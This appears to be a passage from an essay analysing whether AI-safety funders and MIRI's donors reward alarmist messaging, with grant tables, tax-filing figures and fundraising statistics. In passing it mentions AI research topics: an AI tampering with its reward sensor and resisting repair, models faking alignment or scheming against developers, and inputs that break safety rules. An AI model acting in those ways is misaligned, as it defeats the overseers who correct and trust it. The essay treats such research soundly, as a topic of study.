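| 1% | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.050 |
| 95% | 0.0095 |
| 99% | 0.002 |

In this model, a more alarming estimate of the risk helps an applicant only up to 50%. Above that, the problem starts to sound hopeless, and an applicant who puts the chance of extinction at 99% has no more to offer than one who puts it at 1%. Real projects don't have to follow the model. A treaty that stopped the development of superintelligence might remove most of the risk however high it was, and then a higher estimate would always make the treaty look more valuable.

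A sensible grantmaker would use its own estimate of *p* for both applicants, since they are addressing the same risk, and *p* then cancels out of the comparison. If the grantmaker believes the risk is 10% and accepts both claims about *f*, the rival would remove 0.001 percentage points of risk and the institute 0.02. At 95%, the figures are 0.0095 and 0.19. The institute's offer is twenty times as good in both cases. If the rival's application frightens the foundation into moving money from malaria to AI, every AI safety group can compete for that money, including the ones that wrote calmly.

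This suggests that a dishonest applicant has more to gain from exaggerating what its work can do than from exaggerating the danger. A group that believes the risk is 50% can at most double its estimate of *p*, the probability of catastrophe, because no probability exceeds 100%. It could multiply its claim about *f*, the effect of its work, by ten, and nobody could disprove it, because a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point is too small to measure. Critics who suspect that large grants distort what these groups say should probably look for overconfident claims about solutions as well as overstated dangers.

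### The case that brought in the largest funder

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, applied the three criteria to AI in 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year and defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then explained why he wanted to fund work on AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

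Karnofsky's estimates were not especially alarming. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and he expected AI progress to be good on the whole. His "rough impression" was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take. But he thought the stakes were large enough to outweigh the low probability. He also considered the cause neglected. Elon Musk, who had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's research grants, was by then concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

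Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He thought transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". He changed his mind partly because he came to think that it might arrive within 20 years, in which case it might resemble existing AI closely enough for current research to be useful. Conversations with researchers also persuaded him that they had concrete problems to work on. One was that a capable enough AI system, trained by trial and error to maximise a score, might learn to tamper with the sensor reporting the score and then resist anyone who tried to repair it. Researchers could start looking for a design that would not do this long before anyone built a system able to try it.

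The change of mind about timing gives critics some support, because it means a nearer danger can look more tractable. A group may therefore improve its chances with a grantmaker by stressing that the danger is near. This only works up to a point, since a catastrophe expected next month would leave no time for research.

Karnofsky planned to pay for technical research, independent policy analysis, training programmes and organisations already working on the risks. He did not propose campaigns to warn the public. He listed raising the profile of AI risk among the ways a funder could do harm, because it might encourage inaccurate reporting, provoke premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. He also worried that people with grants to discuss the misuse of AI would have "incentives to attract as much attention as possible". Sacks and Weiss-Blatt would make a similar argument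 years later, but Karnofsky, as a funder, took it as a reason to choose grantees carefully.

His essay is good evidence of why Open Philanthropy entered the field, but weaker evidence of what it rewards now. In 2016 he thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. A funder that has since come to want regulation has less reason to fear public attention. He also thought that building a new field sometimes means backing groups "based largely on their leadership and mission", before they have firm plans. A grantmaker who works that way is judging people, and might be more impressed by a deeply worried founder than a relaxed one.

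### What Open Philanthropy asked researchers to do

Nine years later, Open Philanthropy had a much more detailed idea of what it wanted to fund. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, and more if enough good applications came in. It covered 21 research areas in five clusters. Open Philanthropy marked some as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for others.

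| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Looking for inputs that make a model break its safety rules |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Testing when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of misbehaviour too rare to show up in random tests |
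| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Inventing entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems |

Nearly all the favourites are projects that a small team could try on existing models and finish within a couple of years. The cluster with no favourites includes research based on the bleak possibility that every approach now under discussion will fail for superintelligent systems. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund this work, but it wanted applicants to explain how their new approach would deal with an AI that schemes against its developers.

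One would expect that pattern from a funder looking for tractable problems, though it doesn't prove much. The third area with a high bar, the design of more transparent language models, is not particularly pessimistic. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the list was not meant to rank research by importance and favoured subjects its evaluators already knew, so familiarity could explain many of the choices.

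Applicants could be pessimistic about current safety techniques, as the funder was. In explaining the programme, it predicted that many of these techniques would break down as AI systems became more capable, and said it was "far from confident" that any existing technique would still work on systems far beyond human level. A researcher who agrees can write a good application by proposing a technique to try next, but without a proposal there is no work to fund.

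To apply, researchers first sent a 300-word summary. If Open Philanthropy was interested, it asked about their plans, timetable, organisation and costs, with further discussions for larger grants, which could reach about $5 million. It might also ask how the project related to the dangers Open Philanthropy was worried about. But it encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" these subjects, so a researcher could get a grant without being personally alarmed, as long as the work was relevant to those dangers.

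Open Philanthropy issued a separate request for proposals for policy work. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists six criteria: theory of change (an account of how the work would lead to the result), track record, strategic judgment, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. The list does not include how dangerous the applicant believes AI to be. A campaign that might backfire could score lower on project risks, but one that had already helped to pass a law would score well on track record, however frightening its slogans were.

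The grants already mentioned fit these preferences fairly well, since Redwood Research does technical work and Epoch AI mainly measures and forecasts AI progress. Open Philanthropy also requested proposals for better ways to evaluate what AI models can do. Its governance request covered policy, and it supports training through BlueDot Impact. Public warning is the only kind of work without its own subject area in either the technical or the governance request. Some grantees in the other categories do warn the public, and a forecast that AI will soon automate most office work can frighten people whether or not its publisher meant it to.

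### Alarm as an entry condition

A critic can reply that alarm has already influenced the funding before anyone compares research proposals. A foundation that gives only to AI risk work has accepted that the risk is serious. Nobody who thought AI was harmless would set one up, and researchers who think it is harmless don't apply.

All of these funders consider a problem only if they are already concerned about it, which limits what the evidence about tractability can show. That concern may also be self-reinforcing. Karnofsky admitted that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber that made AI risk seem more important than it was. He tried to correct for this by seeking out sceptics. He and his colleagues asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't already know well, and 25 agreed. They met less strong scepticism than they had expected,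 but a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk.

Still, requiring applicants to believe that AI could be catastrophic is different from rewarding them for sounding more alarmed. Once a funder has accepted that risk, an applicant gains little by describing it in more alarming terms, unless the funder wants to pay for alarmist messaging.

### Funders who pay for restriction and warning

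Some funders want to pay for restrictions on AI, or are at least willing to. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), has published a list of priorities that heavily favours restricting AI. It includes certificates for data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. He also wants to support constructive uses of AI, such as in healthcare. According to a copy of SFF's home page on Longterm Wiki, such priorities guide the people who assess applications but do not bind them.

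In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, which included these nine largest recommendations:

| Organisation | Recommended | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | Forecasts and scenarios of advanced AI |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | Opinion polls and policy advocacy |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | Public warnings about superintelligence |
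| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | The LessWrong website and an events venue |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | Policy research |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | Research and training |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | Technical research |

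At least four of the nine (the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute, MIRI and Palisade) put much of their effort into changing what the public or politicians think about AI. SFF recommended a combined $6.4 million for these four, or 19% of its total. That is much more support than Open Philanthropy's requests would lead one to expect, and it is the best evidence for the fifth premise.

SFF's method doesn't obviously favour alarm, though, because it makes assessors think about what the next dollar would do, much as Open Philanthropy's staff do. Each assessor draws a curve for each applicant showing how valuable every further dollar would be. An assessor might think a group's first $200,000 is very valuable because it keeps the staff employed, and the next $200,000 only half as valuable. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he trusts each assessor with further money. Software then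 calculates the grants, and he can adjust them.

The assessors are free to answer as they like, however, and an applicant doesn't have to convince them all. SFF divided its assessors into three panels, and PIBBSS got $1,002,000 from one and $12,000 from another. A campaign that most people find off-putting can still do well if a few assessors admire it. The six members of the largest panel included two people who work at MIRI, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

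SFF also rewards the ability to raise money elsewhere. Applicants that agreed to take part of their grant as a matching pledge got a boost in its calculations. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the recommended funding. An appeal that brings in small donors can therefore help an applicant with SFF too.

For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added separate competitions on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. In announcing the self-enhancement competition, SFF warned that "AI could entirely replace the human species", which is alarmist framing. But SFF was addressing applicants, and it wanted research on technologies that might help people keep pace with AI.

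Tallinn and Open Philanthropy could favour different groups without either of them rewarding alarm for its own sake. Suppose a $10 million campaign has one chance in 2,000 of winning a treaty that would halve the risk of extinction. On average, it removes 0.025% of the risk, whatever the risk is. A funder who puts the risk at 10% expects the campaign to reduce it by 0.0025 percentage points and the technical work in the earlier model to reduce it by 0.018, about seven times as much. At 95%, the expected reductions are 0.024 points for the campaign and 0.0095 for the research, so the campaign looks more than twice as good. This invented example shows how someone who despairs of a technical solution can sensibly fund political work instead. Every measure on Tallinn's list is a remedy of some kind, and a pessimist who has not given up can still offer one.

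### Paying for videos

One argument for public campaigns under the three criteria is that they are neglected. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Jeffrey Ladish, who left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade, came to believe that research on how AI systems evade human control was now plentiful, and that the field needed people who could explain it to everyone else. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, made a similar point when he spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

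Media campaigns have also received money, though not on the scale of the research grants. Besides the collaboration mentioned earlier, ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow, which drew 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on media projects, about an eightieth of what Open Philanthropy expected to spend per month on its technical request. That $100,000 excludes other campaigns, and nobody seems to have published a total.

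Some of this money doesn't require an alarming tone either. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, recruited about a dozen experienced video makers, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about books. It required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, and a video about automation at work counted as much as one about extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs. However, Drew Spartz, the YouTuber who put "murder" in a title, told fellows that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

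These payments fit Sacks's claim that funders pay for alarm, but they are much weaker evidence that a more frightening application gets a bigger grant. A foundation that pays for videos about AI can judge applicants by audience, cost and skill, as a company does when it hires an advertising agency, rather than by how frightening their applications are. Still, a group whose main skill is alarming people can now apply to several funders, and for that group the strong form of the fifth premise is at least partly true.

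### Tractability or reputation

Open Philanthropy may have reasons besides tractability for its preferences. Loud grantees can embarrass a funder, and in 2026 they could also cause it political trouble. The Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes him an easy target. Coefficient declined to comment for that article. A cautious funder in this position might prefer quiet research even if it thought public campaigns worked better.

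For most applicants, the two explanations predict the same decision.

| Applicant | If only tractability matters | If only reputation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, likely to succeed | Grant | Grant |
| Quiet, unlikely to succeed | No grant | Perhaps a grant |
| Loud, likely to succeed | Grant | No grant |
| Loud, unlikely to succeed | No grant | No grant |

If Coefficient rejected an outspoken group that had just helped to pass a safety law, and funded an obscure research programme that its own staff doubted, concern for its reputation would explain the choice better than a search for problems that money can reduce. Such cases would help to distinguish the two motives, but outsiders can rarely check for them because funders seldom publish their rejections or the reasons for them.

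Sacks made his accusation in 2025, and it contained no new information about which projects reduce risk. A sudden fall in Coefficient's grants to outspoken groups soon afterwards would suggest that it was worried about politics, particularly if SFF and other less exposed funders carried on as before. Private advice would be even stronger evidence. If Coefficient's staff urged other donors to support a campaign that Coefficient itself wouldn't fund, they presumably thought the campaign was worth the money.

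The two explanations also overlap. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that careless publicity would make AI researchers hostile. This was a concern about the cause's reputation and also about tractability, because safety research needs AI researchers to take part. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the money flowing to opposing camps had polarised the field and made policymakers treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist. A funder who agreed with her might refuse to support a loud campaign simply because it expected the campaign to fail.

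Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, suggests another possibility. He sees a "real risk" that many AI safety advocates are too close to AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them, though he doesn't think they raise the alarm to help those companies. In that case, how alarmist a proposal sounds wouldn't be the deciding factor. One could test this by comparing how funders treat two equally calm and promising policy proposals, one that the companies could accept and one that would cost them a lot of money. If funders kept choosing the first, neither tractability nor embarrassment about doomers would explain it well.

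### How grantmakers and small donors differ

Grantmakers who ask about tractability and readers who wonder whether a gift would help are asking nearly the same question. Witte called the reader's answer "response efficacy." The grantmaker's formula multiplies the threat, *p*, by the remedy, *f*, so a larger *p* can never make a given *f* less attractive. In Witte's model, however, a reader whose fear outweighs their belief that a gift would help may throw the letter away. A project that removes 0.01% of a 95% risk might still interest a foundation that had no better offers, but an ordinary reader is more likely to notice that 99.99% of the danger would remain and decide that the gift would barely matter.

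Grantmakers can also ask more questions than someone who has only a fundraising letter to go on. An applicant to Open Philanthropy had to explain its plans and budget, and might have to defend both in conversation. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because grantmakers can check whether the team is competent and whether the experiment would work, but they too have to guess at the effect on extinction risk.

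Ordinary donors can get around this problem by leaving the guesswork to a grantmaker. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for the Longview fund that is now closing, told donors that they could support effective organisations without investigating each one's budget, track record and chances of finding money elsewhere. Grantmakers would follow the field for them and could respond to new opportunities within days. The fund dealt with global catastrophe, so its donors were presumably worried already, and the appeal tried to convince them that somebody knew what to do with their money.

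## What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised

Since 2000, MIRI has received money from foundations, billionaires and thousands of ordinary supporters. If alarmist framing raises money, MIRI's income should have risen after it switched from research to public warnings.

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) says it worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and then "pivoted to raising an alarm". Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out the new strategy in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI's message is now among the most pessimistic in the field. In October 2026 its president, Nate Soares, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 50%, but said he didn't think extinction was inevitable, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*.

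MIRI (2026) says it has been warning about extinction for more than two decades. The switch changed its emphasis and how much hope it placed in a technical solution more than its belief that AI was dangerous.

### Income before and after the switch

Yudkowsky founded the organisation as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as its biggest named supporter since then, with $15.9 million by April 2026. Vitalik Buterin is second with $5.4 million, and SFF is third with $3.4 million. Jaan Tallinn gave another $1.6 million in his own name, about as much as the Thiel Foundation. These totals include any matching money the gifts attracted.

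According to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, the organisation received between $0.7 million and $1.3 million a year in contributions from 2010 to 2014. Contributions varied much more over the next ten years.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Main message and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.6M | $1.7M | Research; record summer fundraiser |
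| 2016 | $2.3M | $1.8M | Research |
| 2017 | $5.8M | $2.1M | Research; year-end fundraiser passes its final target |
| 2018 | $5.5M | $3.7M | Research |
| 2019 | $4.5M | $6.1M | Research; last fundraiser for six years |
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | Research |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | Research; cryptocurrency boom |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | Switch to warnings begins |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | Warnings |
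| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | Warnings and policy; new strategy published |

MIRI received 42% of its 2010–2024 total in 2021. Cryptocurrency probably accounted for a large part of that. MIRI says that donors with cryptocurrency fortunes have given a lot in boom years, and Buterin, who helped create Ethereum, is its second-largest named donor. The donors MIRI lists gave about $40 million, while contributions from 2010 to 2024 came to $61.6 million. The other $20 million or more came from donors who gave less than $5,000 or preferred not to be listed, and the latter must have given a great deal.

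Contributions to MIRI fell by about four fifths, from an average of $5.9 million a year in 2017–2020 to $1.1 million a year in 2022–2024. These averages leave out 2021, which was an exceptional year. In 2024, when staff were explaining extinction risk on programmes such as PBS News Hour, contributions fell by about half, from $1,200,992 to $595,907, according to MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025).

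MIRI had stopped asking for money, which usually reduces what a charity receives, so the fall in donations isn't good evidence that its warnings drove donors away. The gifts of 2020 and 2021 had left it with so much money that it ran no fundraisers for six years. At the end of 2024 it still had enough to cover about two years, though it was unsure about its funding after that, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024).

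The figures also can't show whether Open Philanthropy became less willing to fund MIRI when the message changed. Most of the $15.9 million it gave must have arrived before 2022, because all donors together gave only $3.4 million over the next three years. Open Philanthropy may have turned MIRI down, or MIRI may not have applied while it had money in the bank.

New gifts attracted by MIRI's new message can't have paid for Yudkowsky's raise, which weakens the complaint that doom has become lucrative for MIRI's leaders. ProPublica lists his pay as $166,490 in 2021 and $599,970 in 2024. It more than tripled while contributions fell by 98%, and donors gave slightly less in 2024 than he earned that year. The money came largely from reserves that MIRI had built up during its research years. MIRI had also paid that much before, when Edward Kmett, an employee, earned $599,902 in 2021. A critic could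 fairly argue, though, that the donors of 2020 and 2021 already knew how worried Yudkowsky was.

The first big test of whether the public would pay for that message came in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and millions of people watched interviews with the two. But MIRI says it spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book brought in.

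There is no sign of a surge in donations that autumn either. MIRI had net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024, spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more. That implies total income of about $1.9 million before the year-end appeal, including investment returns. The estimate is rough, because MIRI may not count all its net assets as reserves.

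### The December 2025 fundraiser

MIRI likes to keep two years of spending in reserve. It expected to spend about $8 million a year, so it wanted $16 million and was $6 million short. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations, which left MIRI with $4.4 million to raise from donors. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million.

The appeal was alarmist by the definition at the start. It quoted the book's prediction that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. But it also told donors that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless" and, unlike the institute's frightening letter, described a remedy at length. MIRI had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, its staff were meeting members of Congress, and it planned to hire more people for both efforts.

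In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the appeal, some readers wanted to know more about the remedy, including MIRI's outputs and budgets and why they should prefer it to other groups. An employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI tries things nobody else is trying, so a lot of them fail, and that donors who want to buy a specific known product should send it less money. The reply was candid, but Witte would advise a charity with a frightening message to write nearly the opposite.

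Donors gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). With SFF's $1.6 million, the total came to $3,402,437, or 57% of the goal. That percentage slightly overstates how well the appeal did, because SFF's share was a fixed sum and donors gave only 41% of the $4.4 million that MIRI needed from them.

It was still the most successful fundraiser in MIRI's history. According to Soares's 2015 fundraising post, MIRI had also set a record that summer, when it described itself as a research nonprofit working on technical obstacles.

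| | Summer 2015 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | Research | Warnings |
| Number of donors | 263 | About 350 |
| Given by donors | $631,957 | $1,802,437 |
| Average gift | About $2,400 | About $5,150 |

Donors gave almost three times as much in 2025, or a bit more than twice as much after inflation. Most of the increase came from bigger gifts. The number of donors rose by a third, while the average gift more than doubled. A third more donors is not much growth for a decade in which AI went from a specialist subject to front-page news. (The true number for 2025 may be somewhat higher, since MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person.)

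About 50 donors gave roughly $5,000 or more, so most of the others gave less than the average. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors gave 38%, an average of about $3,500 each.

The 195 new donors are the best evidence that the warnings brought in money from the public. If "millions" of views means two million and every new donor was a viewer, about one view in 10,000 led to a gift, and each view brought in an average of 34 cents. That would be a good return for a video, but it is close to an upper limit, because some of the new donors had surely heard of MIRI in other ways and some might have given after a calmer book.

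Returning donors may also have responded to the warnings, since many had not given for years. But they had all supported MIRI before, some when it talked mostly about mathematics.

### Two large gifts in early 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete its fundraising goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, that makes $16.3 million, more than MIRI had received in any calendar year except 2021.

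Moskovitz supplied 61% of the $16.3 million, the anonymous donor 18%, the 350 or so people who answered the appeal 11%, and SFF 10%. So if a more frightening appeal had raised the public's gifts by another 9%, the total would have gone up by 1%.

The anonymous donor seems to have responded to the shortfall. When the fundraiser ended, MIRI was about $2.8 million short of its goal by its first count, and the donor gave slightly more than that, $2.9 million. This fits the Florida experiment, in which people gave far more when a project was close to fully funded. MIRI might never have received the gift if its appeal had raised more. The donor may also have been very afraid of superintelligence, but that wouldn't explain the size of the gift.

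Moskovitz does not seem to have explained his gift in public, and MIRI's announcement gives no reason for it. The announcement names him personally and doesn't mention Coefficient Giving, which leaves open whether anyone there advised him and whether the money came from his personal funds or a charitable account. He could easily have funded the gift either way. Forbes India's *Change agents* put his personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with Cari Tuna. The $10 million gift is about 0.09% of his personal fortune.

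He almost certainly didn't learn about the danger from MIRI's book. A decade earlier, he and Tuna had given $1 million to the Future of Life Institute to reduce AI risk, according to Forbes India. His gift to MIRI is therefore better evidence that worried donors look for organisations that share their worry than that alarming language creates new donors. The book may have convinced him that public warnings work, or that MIRI was good at them. He was also giving more widely in 2026, when he joined Tallinn in funding SFF's grants.

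If Coefficient's staff recommended MIRI to Moskovitz but would not fund it themselves, the gift would help distinguish concern about reputation from doubts about whether the work would succeed. If he ignored their advice, the gift would be evidence about his own views but not much about those of professional grantmakers. Neither he nor Coefficient seems to have published anything that shows which happened.

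### What else could explain the money

A critic can point to MIRI's record fundraiser and $12.9 million in large gifts, which came within months of its most alarming book. More than half of the fundraiser's donors had never given before. If the book had been cheerful, people would probably credit its optimism for the donations.

A defender can reply that MIRI raised less than half of what it needed from donors, even though its appeal included a matching offer and followed one of the year's most widely discussed AI books. MIRI had collected far more in its research years, and most of the new money came from two people, at least one of whom had long been worried about AI.

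The missed goal is weaker evidence than it looks, because MIRI based the $6 million on its budget and reserves, not on what it thought donors would give. It said it was very unsure how much support to expect. The same gifts would have looked like a success if the goal had been $3 million.

Several other things affected the December total by unknown amounts, and the matching offer was probably one of the most important. MIRI says that many donors rallied in the final days to secure the full $1.6 million from SFF. Its first count in January put donors' gifts at just over $1.6 million, almost exactly where the matching money ran out. The figure later rose to $1.8 million as MIRI processed late cheques, employers' contributions and other payments. The closeness of the first count to the limit may be a coincidence, but supporters may also have watched the total and stopped giving once the match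 was secure. If so, they would have been afraid of losing SFF's money, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

MIRI had also used matching offers in its research fundraisers. In 2017 it used up a $300,000 matching offer and passed its highest fundraising target, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). The following year, a group of professional poker players offered to match gifts.

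The deadline mattered too. Donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, so 71% of the money arrived in the last week of the year. They gave $582,427 on 31 December alone. MIRI's warnings were no more frightening that day than on 10 December, but the matching offer and the American tax year were about to end. The warnings may still have helped, since many people may have decided to give when they read the book and then waited until the last moment.

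Six years without a fundraiser could have either increased or reduced what MIRI raised in the next one. Loyal supporters may have saved up money or felt it was time to give again, in which case a comparison with earlier fundraisers would overstate the new message's effect. But other supporters had probably lost touch or committed their donations elsewhere. MIRI wondered how many people who had paid for research would also pay for communications and policy work.

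Cryptocurrency prices fell through much of the last quarter of 2025, which probably reduced the total, and MIRI thinks it may have lost some gifts as a result. High cryptocurrency prices had helped its fundraising in 2021, so the difference between the research years and the warning years is partly due to those prices.

Progress in AI itself may also have prompted some gifts. In 2025, AI agents began to automate software tasks that take people hours, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary. Someone who watched an agent do an afternoon's work in a few minutes might have given to MIRI without reading any of its warnings. The attack on Hugging Face came too late to affect any of these gifts.

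The fundraiser of a neighbouring organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, gives some idea of how a calmer appeal could do. Lightcone asked for $2 million, mainly to keep LessWrong and related projects going, and had raised $1,457,155, according to its *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. That is about four fifths of what MIRI's donors gave. Lightcone drew on a community with many of the same members, but its appeal led with infrastructure rather than extinction. The comparison is rough because one or two large gifts could account for much of Lightcone's total, and because Lightcone also built the website for MIRI's book.

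A second MIRI fundraiser would help answer the question, but MIRI had not announced one by early November 2026, and after the gifts from Moskovitz and the anonymous donor it may not need to. It had begun a new publicity campaign about extinction, with a video for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. A LessWrong user complained in *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) that the video made people feel that extinction would be bad, which they already knew, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Another user thought the video was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

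If MIRI asked for money in December 2026 and raised twice as much as the year before, the new campaign could be the reason, but so could the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic or a rise in the price of cryptocurrency.

### What a fair test would need

Only an experiment like the imaginary institute's could separate the effect of the wording from that of everything else. If a charity sent a calm letter to a random half of its mailing list and a frightening one to the other half on the same day, any matching offer, deadline or news about AI would affect both halves equally.

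The number of people who should get each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is the share of readers who give after the calm letter and *p*₂ the share who give after the frightening one. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, which allows a false alarm one time in twenty when the letters work equally well. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The part in square brackets measures how much the two shares would vary by luck.

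If the frightening letter raises the response from 1% to 1.2%, as in the earlier example, then

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.011856) / 0.002² ≈ 42,600,

so the charity needs about 85,000 people in all. The difference between the letters is squared, which makes small effects very expensive to find. For a 9% rise in the number of donors, as large as the biggest increase in gifts that the Finnish experiment left room for, each letter would have to reach about 200,000 people.

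MIRI has had 4,872 contributors in total. About 4,680 of them had given before the December 2025 appeal, and 155 of those, or 3.3%, gave again. Suppose MIRI had sent half of these past donors a calm appeal and the other half a frightening one. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the better appeal had raised the response rate from 3.3% to about 4.9%, an increase of roughly half. None of the research on fear gives reason to expect an effect that big. A realistic test would need several charities to pool their lists, or one charity to repeat the experiment for many years.

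Testing whether fear works only alongside a convincing remedy, as Witte's model implies, would take a still larger test. The charity would need four letters: a calm and a frightening version, each with and without a good account of what the gift would achieve. It would then compare the effect of fear with and without the remedy, and the difference between those two effects is noisier than either effect alone. If fear raised the response rate by 0.2 percentage points more with the remedy than without it, each letter would have to reach about 85,000 people, or 340,000 in all.

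So far this only counts donors, and a charity cares more about money. Suppose that 99 donors in every 100 give $100 and the other one gives $5,000. The average gift is $149, and a third of the money comes from 1% of the donors. If the frightening letter happens to reach two more of the generous ones, it gains $10,000 that has nothing to do with its wording. To allow for this, one multiplies *n* by the average of the squared gifts divided by the square of the average gift:

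(0.99 × 100² + 0.01 × 5,000²) / 149² ≈ 11.7.

The charity would now have to send each letter to about half a million people to detect a 20% rise in revenue.

Real donors' gifts are even more unequal than that. If MIRI had divided its December donors into two groups that gave $900,000 each, and one group had also included Moskovitz's $10 million, that group's letter would have looked twelve times as good as the other. A charity can reduce the problem by sorting people by past gifts before it randomises them, so that each letter reaches the same number of big donors. It can also decide beforehand to count any gift above, say, $1,000 as $1,000. But with that cap, the test measures how ordinary donors react, and they supplied only a small part of MIRI's new money.

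Finally, the charity should track both groups for at least a year, in case the frightening letter only leads people to make their December gifts early, or attracts new donors but tires existing ones. At the averages from MIRI's fundraiser, the charity would gain about $35,000 from ten extra new donors and lose about $36,000 if five returning donors didn't give the following year.
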